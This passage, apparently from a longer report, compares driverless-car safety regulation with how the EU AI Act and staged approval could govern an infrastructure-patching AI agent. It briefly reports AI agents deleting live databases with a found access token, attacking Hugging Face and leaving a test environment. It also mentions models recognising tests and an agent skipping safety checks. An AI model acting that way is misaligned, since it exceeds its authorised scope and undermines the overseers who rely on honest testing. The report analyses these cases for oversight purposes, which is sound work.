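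Type approval can stop an unsafe product before it reaches the road, but it also delays safe ones. Under self-certification, new products arrive sooner, and other road users carry part of the risk until somebody notices a defect.

### Why fixed tests suit conventional cars

The US brake standard for light vehicles requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. This one test is informative because stopping distance depends on a few physical quantities, such as speed, weight, grip and brake temperature. An engineer who has measured it at one speed can estimate it for others. Cars of the same type also have the same brakes, within manufacturing tolerances that the maker can check.

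The brake test doesn't have to establish when the car should brake, because the driver decides that. Drivers also take a short test, which works reasonably well because a person who can handle a roundabout and a busy junction will usually cope with a junction the examiner didn't choose. Software may not generalise in the same way.

A fixed test is also unreliable if the product can detect it. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run their emission controls fully only during it. Volkswagen did this deliberately, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, the regulator gets a result that doesn't hold in ordinary use.

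### What automated driving changed

The maker of an automated vehicle must first state where and when the vehicle can drive itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval of driverless systems, calls these conditions the operational design domain. The domain might be limited to certain districts of one city, roads up to a given speed, and weather without snow. The vehicle must recognise the limits of its domain and anticipate leaving it. At the boundary it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop in a stable state.

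A domain narrows the range of situations to test, but the range is still not finite. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, so test cases should cover all the essential scenarios in the design. Testers commonly divide the domain into categories, such as weather, road type and nearby traffic, and combine them. Singapore AISI gives similar advice for agents, and both approaches depend on choosing the right categories.

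Many hazards inside the domain arise without any fault. A camera system that mistakes a pale lorry for bright sky may be working exactly as its engineers built it. The older standard ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics and software, while ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers cases like the camera's under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Engineers reduce the known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones with simulations and road tests. They can never show that no unknown hazards remain, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

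The EU regulation uses the same idea. Its definition of operational safety includes missed detections, fog and foreseeable misuse, which it describes as hazards "without system faults". Most of the agent failures in earlier sections also happen without any component breaking, as when an agent restarts one database server while another is still recovering.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the maker to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must address, and the maker must justify leaving any out, but it doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. An independent assessor reviews the safety case. The maker must also choose measurements that would show, once the vehicles are in use, if an assumption in the argument was wrong. A safety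 case exposes assumptions that a test score would hide, but a convincing one can still omit a hazard that neither the maker nor the assessor thought of.

### The UN regulation of 2026

The United Nations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, after about ten years of work. According to Sidley's account of the draft, they combine several kinds of evidence:

- Auditors examine the maker's safety management, from development until after the vehicles are in service.
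- The maker submits a safety case for the stated operational design domain.
- Track tests, road tests and simulations support the safety case, and the maker has to show that the simulations are credible.
- The maker monitors vehicles in service and reports safety-relevant events to the authorities.
- A recorder in each vehicle stores data about such events.

A track test can reproduce a dangerous situation on demand, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. Road tests expose the vehicle to ordinary, unstaged traffic. Reports from vehicles in use can reveal problems that both kinds of test missed, and the audit checks whether the company would notice such problems and respond to them.

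Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on these methods than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The rules set no numerical limit on crashes. One requirement for an automated driving system (ADS) is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which no finite test can confirm. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) summarises the overall standard as being at least as safe as a competent human driver.

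The rules' legal effect depends on the country. AFP's report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, describes two votes on identical texts. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including EU members, Japan and Britain, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. A 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, has no such mutual recognition, and each country decides how to put the rules into its own law. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy them into its regulations.

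Sources disagree on when the rules take effect. A UN official told AFP that he expected January 2027, while Connected Automated Driving reported that it would be about a month after early July. January fits the procedure of the 1958 agreement, which gives its members six months to object.

Other authorities are proceeding in steps. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The EU had limited each driverless vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. In March 2026, the EU removed the limit only for automated valet parking, which involves low speeds in predefined car parks.

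### How many miles a safety claim needs

Regulators combine these kinds of evidence partly because test driving alone takes too long. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The question is how many miles without a death would show, with 95 percent confidence, that driverless cars have no higher rate. The calculation is the rule of three from the earlier section, with miles in place of runs:

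(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ᴺ = 0.05

N ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that driverless cars are somewhat safer than human drivers can take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence before release.

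Injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them takes fewer miles to collect. At the human rate of about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

Driverless fleets have since driven far enough for comparisons of this kind. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo published one in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates from police records, adjusted for the cities and road types where Waymo operates. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. In November 2026, HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* cited a newer company figure of 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

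These differences are so large that only large errors in the method could reverse them. Waymo still chooses when and where its cars drive, and adjusting for location may not remove all of that advantage. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a lower standard than the competent driver in the UN rules. On the other hand, police records miss some human crashes, which makes people look safer than they are. Outsiders can check part of the analysis because US companies must report driverless crashes to NHTSA.

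The comparison provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the human rate, 56.7 million miles would produce only about 0.6 deaths, so even a record with no deaths would be compatible with a rate almost five times the human one. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, has long argued that companies need hundreds of millions of miles before they can make claims about fatalities.

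The calculation assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Littlewood's co-author Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Robotaxi companies update their software regularly, so millions of safe miles may have been driven by a version that is no longer on the road. The test-run arithmetic for agents makes the same assumption.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that releasing driverless cars earlier might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, although the public reaction to a serious crash could stop the industry. Two problems that companies found only after their cars were in service illustrate this tradeoff.

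### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over out of traffic, as it was designed to do after a side impact. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about six metres.

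California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

Cruise had California's approval before the crash, and a better list of tests might not have prevented it. In a staged side impact, pulling over would have been correct. In a test with a pedestrian in front of the car, the tester would probably have measured the braking and ended the test when the car stopped. The harm came after that point, when the car pulled over, a manoeuvre intended to make the situation safer.

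A general rule might not have prevented it either. The EU regulation requires a vehicle involved in an accident to aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. To catch the problem, an assessor would still have had to ask what that manoeuvre could do to someone under the vehicle.

The case also exposed a weakness in how incidents are reported after release. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors the company admitted to submitting a false report. Regulators who accept more uncertainty before release depend on complete reports afterwards.

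### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. With the new predictions, the software could classify the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and make the car drive on.

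Neither part was dangerous alone, and the same was true of the two overlapping restarts in the database cluster. The older feature would have passed a test before August, and a test of the new predictions might have measured only their accuracy. To find the problem in advance, someone had to test the new release beside a stopped school bus long enough to see whether the car stayed there.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers traced the cause that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo reported 12 related police citations and no collisions, so a comparison based only on crashes would have missed the defect.

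The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its software fix was sufficient and its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

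The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency, describes one in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed it. The software had stopped the car correctly, but the person acting as a safeguard gave it the wrong information. An engineer who approves an agent's restarts based on a brief message could make the same kind of mistake.

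Koopman judged in early 2026 that the recall had not fully solved the problem (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). On 9 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times).

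Type approval of the original system would not have prevented this, because the August release changed its behaviour. To catch the defect, an authority would have had to review the update and think to check how it handled school buses. Monitoring found the defect quickly, and Waymo could repair every car because it owns them all. But Waymo itself had validated the fix before deploying it, so the repair needed independent checking as much as the original release did. Cameras on the buses, which neither the car nor the company controlled, provided some of that checking. For an agent, the equivalent would be logs that it cannot edit and that someone outside the company that made it can read.

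### Roads and computer networks

A car can steer, accelerate and brake, and these remain its only ways to move. An agent on a network can gain new abilities during a run by finding a password or writing a script. PocketOS's agent could delete the live database only because it had found an access token. An agent may therefore become able to do things outside the domain in which it was tested.

Most other drivers also want to avoid a crash. Some people do interfere with robotaxis, and in 2023 protesters in San Francisco stopped several by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. An attacker who uses prompt injection instead wants the agent to keep working, and can try thousands of versions of the attack until one succeeds. A vehicle's record in ordinary traffic is good evidence of how it will perform in similar traffic, but an agent's record without attacks is weak evidence of how it will behave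 during one.

The largest difference between vehicles and agents is in how safe it is to stop. A stationary car is usually safe, though not always. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled in the streets, and HeadTopics reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. An agent can also stop safely between two independent patches. But if it stops while converting a database to a new format, both the old program and the new one may be unable to read the data. Finishing may then be the safest action, even though something has gone wrong.

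Agents also lack a human benchmark. Waymo can compare its crashes with police records, but no public register records how many outages human administrators cause per thousand patches. Without that figure, a company can't tell whether an agent that causes one outage in 500 runs is worse than its own staff.

### An operational design domain for the patching agent

Several researchers have proposed operational design domains for AI systems that don't drive. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that most algorithm audits examine a system's general properties without considering where it operates. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines a domain for financial agents by use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and the consequences of failure.

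For the patching agent, a company might start with 60 web servers that share the traffic of its online shop. A draft could look like this:

| Condition | Limit | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 60 listed web servers, one out of service at a time | One server also runs a payroll export that nobody recorded. |
| Actions | Install signed patches, restart, undo a patch | A patch can contain an installation script that changes other settings. |
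| Access | One account that works only on these servers | A configuration file on a server contains the database password. |
| Time and load | Sunday 01:00 to 05:00, traffic below a fifth of its peak | Traffic rises after a restart has begun. |
| Information | Scan results and notices from two suppliers | An attacker hides instructions in a notice. |
| Exit | Finish or undo the current patch, stop, call an engineer | Half the servers run a new version that can't share customer logins with the old one. |

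Some leaks have ordinary technical fixes. The company can remove the password from the file and make the database refuse connections from the web servers' maintenance account. It can also enforce the list of machines and the time window with a gate that checks each tool call. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) offers a suitable format, in which each permission combines an action, a resource and a scope, such as "restart, web server, one at a time on Sunday night". The same restart can be legitimate for this agent and forbidden for one that answers customers. However, the permission describes only the request, so "install a signed patch" is within the domain even if the patch's installation script turns off a firewall.

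The unrecorded payroll export is harder to deal with. The EU regulation lists conditions that a vehicle must recognise, including rain, fog, light, lane markings and the time of day, all of which sensors or a map can detect. *Agent Reliability Profiles* likewise expects an agent to notice when it is outside its assessed domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. But no scan reveals a dependency that only someone in the accounts department remembers, so the agent would be outside its domain even though every measured condition was satisfied.

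A vehicle can also recognise the boundary and still fail to respond safely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that would slow down, but might not stop, after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road.

The agent's own work also moves the servers out of the domain, whereas a car barely changes the road it drives on. If the tests covered version 5.1 of the web server software, the first successful patch leaves one server running version 5.2, which nobody has tested with this agent. The company could patch one server, observe it for a day and then add the new version to the domain, but a Monday deadline leaves little time for that.

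Engineers need to solve the problem of incompatible logins before the run starts. They can first install an intermediate version that accepts both kinds of login, so that the agent can stop after any server without locking customers out. But someone has to know that the patch will make the logins incompatible. A second agent adds further conditions. *Agent Reliability Profiles* includes the channel between agents in their combined domain, because one agent can delegate a task or pass on a credential that the other was never meant to have.

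Even if the limits of a system's operating domain are imperfectly enforced, the company can narrow them when a fault appears. While Waymo was developing a remedy for the flooded roads, it added weather restrictions and changed its maps, according to NHTSA. After its cars entered closed construction zones, it restricted freeway driving. Similarly, after a failed patch, a company could withdraw an agent's permission for that kind of server within minutes, provided the agent isn't in the middle of a change.

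The draft domain covers 60 of the company's 400 servers. Extending it to the database cluster would require new tests, new limits and a different way for the agent to stop. Until then, people would have to patch the other 340 servers, and the instruction to patch every critical vulnerability by Monday would be too broad for the agent to accept.

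## How the EU AI Act's conformity assessment applies to agents

A company can choose whether to write an operational design domain for its patching agent, but the EU AI Act of 2024 will require a comparable step for some AI systems. The maker, which the Act calls the provider, will have to state the system's intended purpose and show before sale that it meets the legal requirements for that purpose. The procedure follows Decision 768/2008, which suits products that change rarely and in separate steps.

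### Two ways to be high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An AI system is, roughly, a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The patching agent fits this definition because it infers from scan results which commands to run, and those commands change the servers.

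Most of the Act's safety requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because the Act lists its use:

| | Regulated products (Annex I) | Listed uses (Annex III) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI that is a product needing third-party assessment, or a safety component of one, such as some medical software | Specific uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure |
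| Assessor | Depends on the product law, often a notified body | The provider itself, except for some biometric systems |
| Start date | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

Either way, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack.

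For most listed uses, the provider checks its own system and declares that it conforms. Few outsiders may have examined an agent before the provider makes this declaration. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products, in which fewer than 10 percent of developers reported an external safety evaluation.

Notified bodies will mainly assess agents that are part of regulated products, such as an agent that suggests diagnoses. They will need a designation for the type of AI they assess. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies for these designations.

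### Later dates and unfinished standards

The same regulation set the dates in the table. It postponed the requirements by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

It also clarified that a provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until the design changes significantly. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's underlying model is a significant design change. If it is, the exemption won't last long for most agents, because their providers change models often.

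The missing documents are harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 only the quality management standard had completed its public enquiry. The other six main standards were still working drafts, and the risk management standard had drawn more than 400 requests for reconsideration. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. A provider can show conformity in other ways, but it must then persuade the authorities that its own methods are good enough.

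### Whether the patching agent is high-risk

Whether an AI system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this test but are not binding. The Commission published the draft in May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

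An agent sold to patch an online shop's web servers is outside all eight areas the Act lists, so it isn't high-risk. The classification is less clear if an electricity company buys an agent to patch the computers that control its grid, because the Act lists AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

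Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, calls these the purpose-based and consequence-based routes.

The provider could argue that its agent is exempt because patching is a cybersecurity task. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's analysis, finds that the Commission draws the same distinction.

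The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of examples, includes a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for cyber threats. The Commission considers this system outside the high-risk category, but it only alerts staff and works independently of the technology that controls the grid. The patching agent would restart the grid's control computers. If it took two offline at once, operators might be unable to prevent a power cut.

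The case for calling this agent high-risk is therefore stronger than its cybersecurity purpose suggests. The July amendment supports that case with a new paragraph confirming that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety are safety components. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Still, the provider has a reasonable argument, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

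Nannini and colleagues classify IT operations agents, including those that install patches, as high-risk whenever they work in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's examples are narrower and exclude AI that handles trouble tickets or predicts network load.

The system would still be high-risk if an engineer approved every restart, because the European Commission takes the view that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. Dividing the work among a scanning agent, a planning agent and an installing agent wouldn't change the classification either, because the Commission treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

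### Agents sold for any task

Broad goals create a different classification problem. If a provider advertises an agent for "any office task", a customer could use it to screen job applicants, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system is high-risk because its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

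The provider then has to meet the high-risk requirements or restrict the product. Nannini and colleagues recommend restricting it by technical means as well as by contract. For example, the provider could block the office agent from connecting to recruitment software.

A customer can also change an agent's classification. If the electricity company buys the online shop's agent and gives it access to the grid's computers, the company may have changed the agent's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The company would then legally become the provider and have to carry out the assessment itself. Under the July amendment, the original provider would have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

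The transfer of responsibility makes sense because the electricity company knows its own network best. But the company may know little about the model, and the original provider doesn't have to help if it ruled out high-risk use.

### What applies to an agent that isn't high-risk

The online shop's agent still has to comply with the Act's prohibitions, including those on harmful manipulation. Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that deal with people or generate content. Providers and deployers must also help their staff learn about AI. None of these duties involves testing whether the agent will damage a network.

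Other EU laws fill part of this gap. The Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software and requires protection against attackers, but Nannini and colleagues point out that it doesn't require software to be harmless when it works as designed. The EU's general product safety law probably doesn't cover software sold without a physical product. Nannini and colleagues conclude that for agents outside the high-risk category, no EU law requires proof of general safety before sale.

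Many of the agents that have already caused damage fall into this gap. Nannini and colleagues list no high-risk use for ordinary coding agents, the kind that deleted live databases at Replit and PocketOS, so the AI Act's conformity assessment would probably not apply to them even after December 2027.

### Accuracy, robustness and oversight

If the grid company's agent is high-risk, its provider has to show that the agent is accurate, among other things. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that accuracy presupposes a standard for judging outputs as correct or incorrect, which many tasks lack. Their example is an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention.

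A tester can measure some of a patching agent's work, such as how many vulnerabilities it removed and whether each service works afterwards. But there is no agreed answer to whether the agent should interrupt a payroll job to fix a serious flaw or leave the flaw open until Monday. The provider could avoid some of these choices by narrowing the agent's purpose, for example to installing approved patches on listed machines at set times. The objection is therefore strongest against agents with broad goals. Even for the narrower agent, the provider would have to choose its own measures until there is a harmonised standard, and an authority might later reject them.

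Gardhouse and Oueslati consider the Act's robustness requirement more useful for agents, but they think it focuses too narrowly on technical redundancy, such as backup systems. A backup server doesn't help if an agent's objective gradually shifts, or if a fault appears only after months of use.

They also criticise the requirement that a person be able to stop the system, because an agent may have no safe state to return to, for example when it stops halfway through a database conversion. Rules about when to stop would have to be part of the design.

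Nannini and colleagues suggest a way to keep human approval from halting all of an agent's work. If the agent needs permission to restart one server, the harness should hold only the steps that depend on that restart and let the agent keep working on unrelated machines. Once a person has decided, the harness should check the waiting steps again, because conditions may have changed.

They also argue that instructions alone cannot ensure oversight or security, because a model may have learned to evade supervision from examples of people doing so, or because training rewarded it. They therefore want limits enforced outside the model. For example, an agent that summarises email should have permission only to read the inbox. The same reasoning supports a gate that checks each of the patching agent's tool calls.

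### Which changes need a new assessment

The provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) of the Act defines with two conditions:

substantial modification = unforeseen change and (effect on compliance or change of intended purpose)

The first condition is that the provider didn't foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment. An unforeseen change that affects neither compliance nor the purpose doesn't need a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to three ways an agent's behaviour can change.

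The simplest case is choosing tools from a documented list. The patching agent uses a package manager on one server and a central management tool on another. If the provider tested and documented both, the agent is working as assessed, even if it takes its steps in an unusual order. The same applies to looking up documents or using information from earlier in the run.

Retraining an agent on deployment data may be a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan and test for it in the first assessment. For example, if the provider retrains the agent every month on its customers' patching records, each update changes the model's parameters and could alter decisions that the original tests covered.

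Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after sale doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change and its effect on performance in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but the FDA reviews those plans before approving the device, whereas for most listed uses under the AI Act, the provider assesses its own plan. A provider could be tempted to describe the permitted changes so broadly that almost any update would qualify.

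The hardest case is unforeseen drift, in which the agent's behaviour changes without an update. An agent might find a new way to combine its tools, or build up memories that influence later runs. Suppose the patching agent's backup check keeps timing out on one server, and the agent stores a note that it can skip the check. Weeks later, it follows the note and skips the check on other servers. Its model, code and list of tools haven't changed, but it no longer behaves as it did when the provider assessed it.

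This modification has no obvious date. The EU's general product rules raise a similar difficulty, because they treat a modified product as new only if somebody supplies it or puts it into service again. Nannini and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this happens when an agent changes while the same customer keeps using it. They consider the deepest tension in the present rules to be that the rules assume separate changes to a product, while an agent may adapt continuously.

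### The claim about untraceable drift

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If a provider can't detect when its agent no longer behaves as it did when assessed, it can't show that the agent is still accurate, robust and under effective oversight, or tell whether the agent needs a new assessment.

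The paper, published in April 2026, goes too far in calling this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". The requirements for listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, and they now start in December 2027. Elsewhere, the paper itself limits the requirements to systems sold after the applicable dates.

Its substance is more persuasive, partly because the condition is so strong. If nobody can trace an agent's changes, the agent will fail almost any rule requiring its provider to trace them. The practical question is how many agents fit that description.

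The paper proposes steps that would make some drift traceable. The provider should save versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules at set intervals, compare the agent's behaviour with the results of the original assessment, and define how much change triggers a review. It should also be able to replay past runs, because otherwise it can't distinguish drift from ordinary variation between runs.

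For the skipped backup checks, this could work well. The log would show every change made without a check, and a gate could block such changes. Drift is harder to detect if it only makes a known failure more frequent. Suppose the agent caused an outage in 1 percent of runs during the assessment, and the rate has since doubled. The provider would need roughly 900 runs to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A customer that patches every weekend would take 17 years to supply them. A provider with 100 such customers could collect them in nine weeks. But if the drift comes from one customer's stored memories, combining its records with those of the other 99 will mask it.

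A provider can also remove sources of drift by fixing the model version, erasing the agent's memory after each run and preventing the agent from adding tools. Changes in the customer's network could still alter the results, but the provider would know that the agent itself had not changed. The claim therefore doesn't rule out every high-risk agent, and applies most clearly to those that keep their own memories, write their own tools or work in groups. Nannini and colleagues add that the methods needed to demonstrate conformity for groups of agents have not yet been published.

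The European Commission's position that existing definitions cover agents doesn't contradict this, because a law can apply to a product that can't comply with it. In its answer, the Commission doesn't explain when drift becomes a substantial modification, and it describes its views on agents as "only preliminary". It mentions a call for tenders that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. It is also preparing guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies that supply, change and use AI systems. Those could clarify who has to act after a change, though not necessarily how anyone would detect the change.

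### The tested model and the deployed agent

Most agents use a general-purpose model from another company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The Act separately requires that company to supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, protect it and report serious incidents. The law presumes such risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can designate others, and may consider how autonomously a model works and which tools it can use.

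These duties already apply, unlike the requirements for high-risk systems, but they cover the model rather than the agent built on it. The model's provider may test the model in its own harness, with tools it has chosen. The agent's provider then adds other tools and instructions, and the customer adds passwords and a network. No test of the model alone would have included the access token that PocketOS's agent found.

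The Act makes the provider of a high-risk agent responsible for the whole system, including a model supplied by another company. The provider must obtain the model's documentation and include the model's known weaknesses in its risk assessment. The July regulation requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will give. However, a small company may have little power to negotiate with a large model developer.

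If the agent isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't require anyone to assess the combination in this way. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model normally takes on the model provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most agent developers use far less.

Responsibility for deliberate misuse is also divided unevenly. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that model providers must address the risk that someone will use a model for a cyberattack, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties. The EU's voluntary code of practice on how model providers can comply includes risks from interactions between agents, but it doesn't explain how to reduce them or who is responsible. The attack on Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's agents is an example of this kind of risk.

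If the supplier replaces the model, the agent's behaviour may change even though the agent's provider has done nothing. The provider could count the replacement as foreseen if it had planned and tested for it, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It is safer for the provider to keep using the assessed version and test the next one before switching, which requires the supplier to keep the old version available.

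Supervision is also split between the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and national authorities. Since the July amendment, the AI Office supervises both the model and the agent if the same company or group develops them. National authorities supervise most other agents, including all those for critical infrastructure. If an independent company builds the grid agent on OpenAI's model, an outage investigation could therefore involve a national authority for the agent and the AI Office for the model.

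### Monitoring and incident reports

The provider of a high-risk agent must also follow a plan for monitoring it after sale. For an agent, this monitoring may be more informative than the initial assessment, because it covers real networks and later behaviour. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of listed systems will then have three months before the requirements apply.

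Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the patching agent deletes a grid computer's settings and engineers restore them within an hour, the provider may not have to report it. In the US, medical device makers must report dangerous malfunctions even if nobody was harmed. Similar reports would be especially useful for agents, because the same failure could happen to a customer without a working backup.

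*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough. AI Agents Are Testing* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software registry. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report that the Act requires from model providers. Since August, the Commission has had the power to restrict or withdraw models. It has also sent providers its first formal requests for information, which cover topics including outside testing and monitoring after release.

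A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission also told Soares that a model provider's duties begin with the main training run and last until the model is retired. On this reading, those duties cover the test incidents of 2026 even if the model was never for sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on this, because the Act is a product law and placing a product on the market is one of its central concepts.

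Withdrawal may achieve little even for a released model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He wants regulators to clarify what they can demand to prevent the next incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

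## Approving agents in stages, with monitoring after release

Cutting off a model's internet access until its provider fixes a fault is less drastic than withdrawing the model. A company can also approve an agent in stages, starting with a limited job, observing the results, and then widening or narrowing the job.

Each approval covers one combination of model version, harness, permissions and setting. If any of these changes, the company has to reopen the approval, because the evidence for it came from the old combination. For an ordinary patching agent, the company's own engineers could make the approval decisions, and a regulator or insurer could ask to see their records.

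### Four stages for the patching agent

The company with 400 servers might use the following plan. The numbers are only examples.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for moving on | What stops the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Scan the 400 servers and propose a patching plan | Engineers check six plans and find no missing servers or unsafe restarts | Any attempt to change a server or scan an unlisted one |
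| Test network | Patch and restart copies of the servers | 300 runs without a forbidden action, many from difficult starting points | A forbidden action or a false report of success |
| 5% of machines | Patch 20 live servers, with an engineer approving each change | 200 server patches without an outage, and few rejected requests | An outage, a request outside the authorised scope, or a patch that the agent can't undo |
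| Wider use | Patch 60 web servers, then other groups, without approval for routine steps | Good results in one group before the next is added | The same events, or more failed patches than the company agreed to accept |

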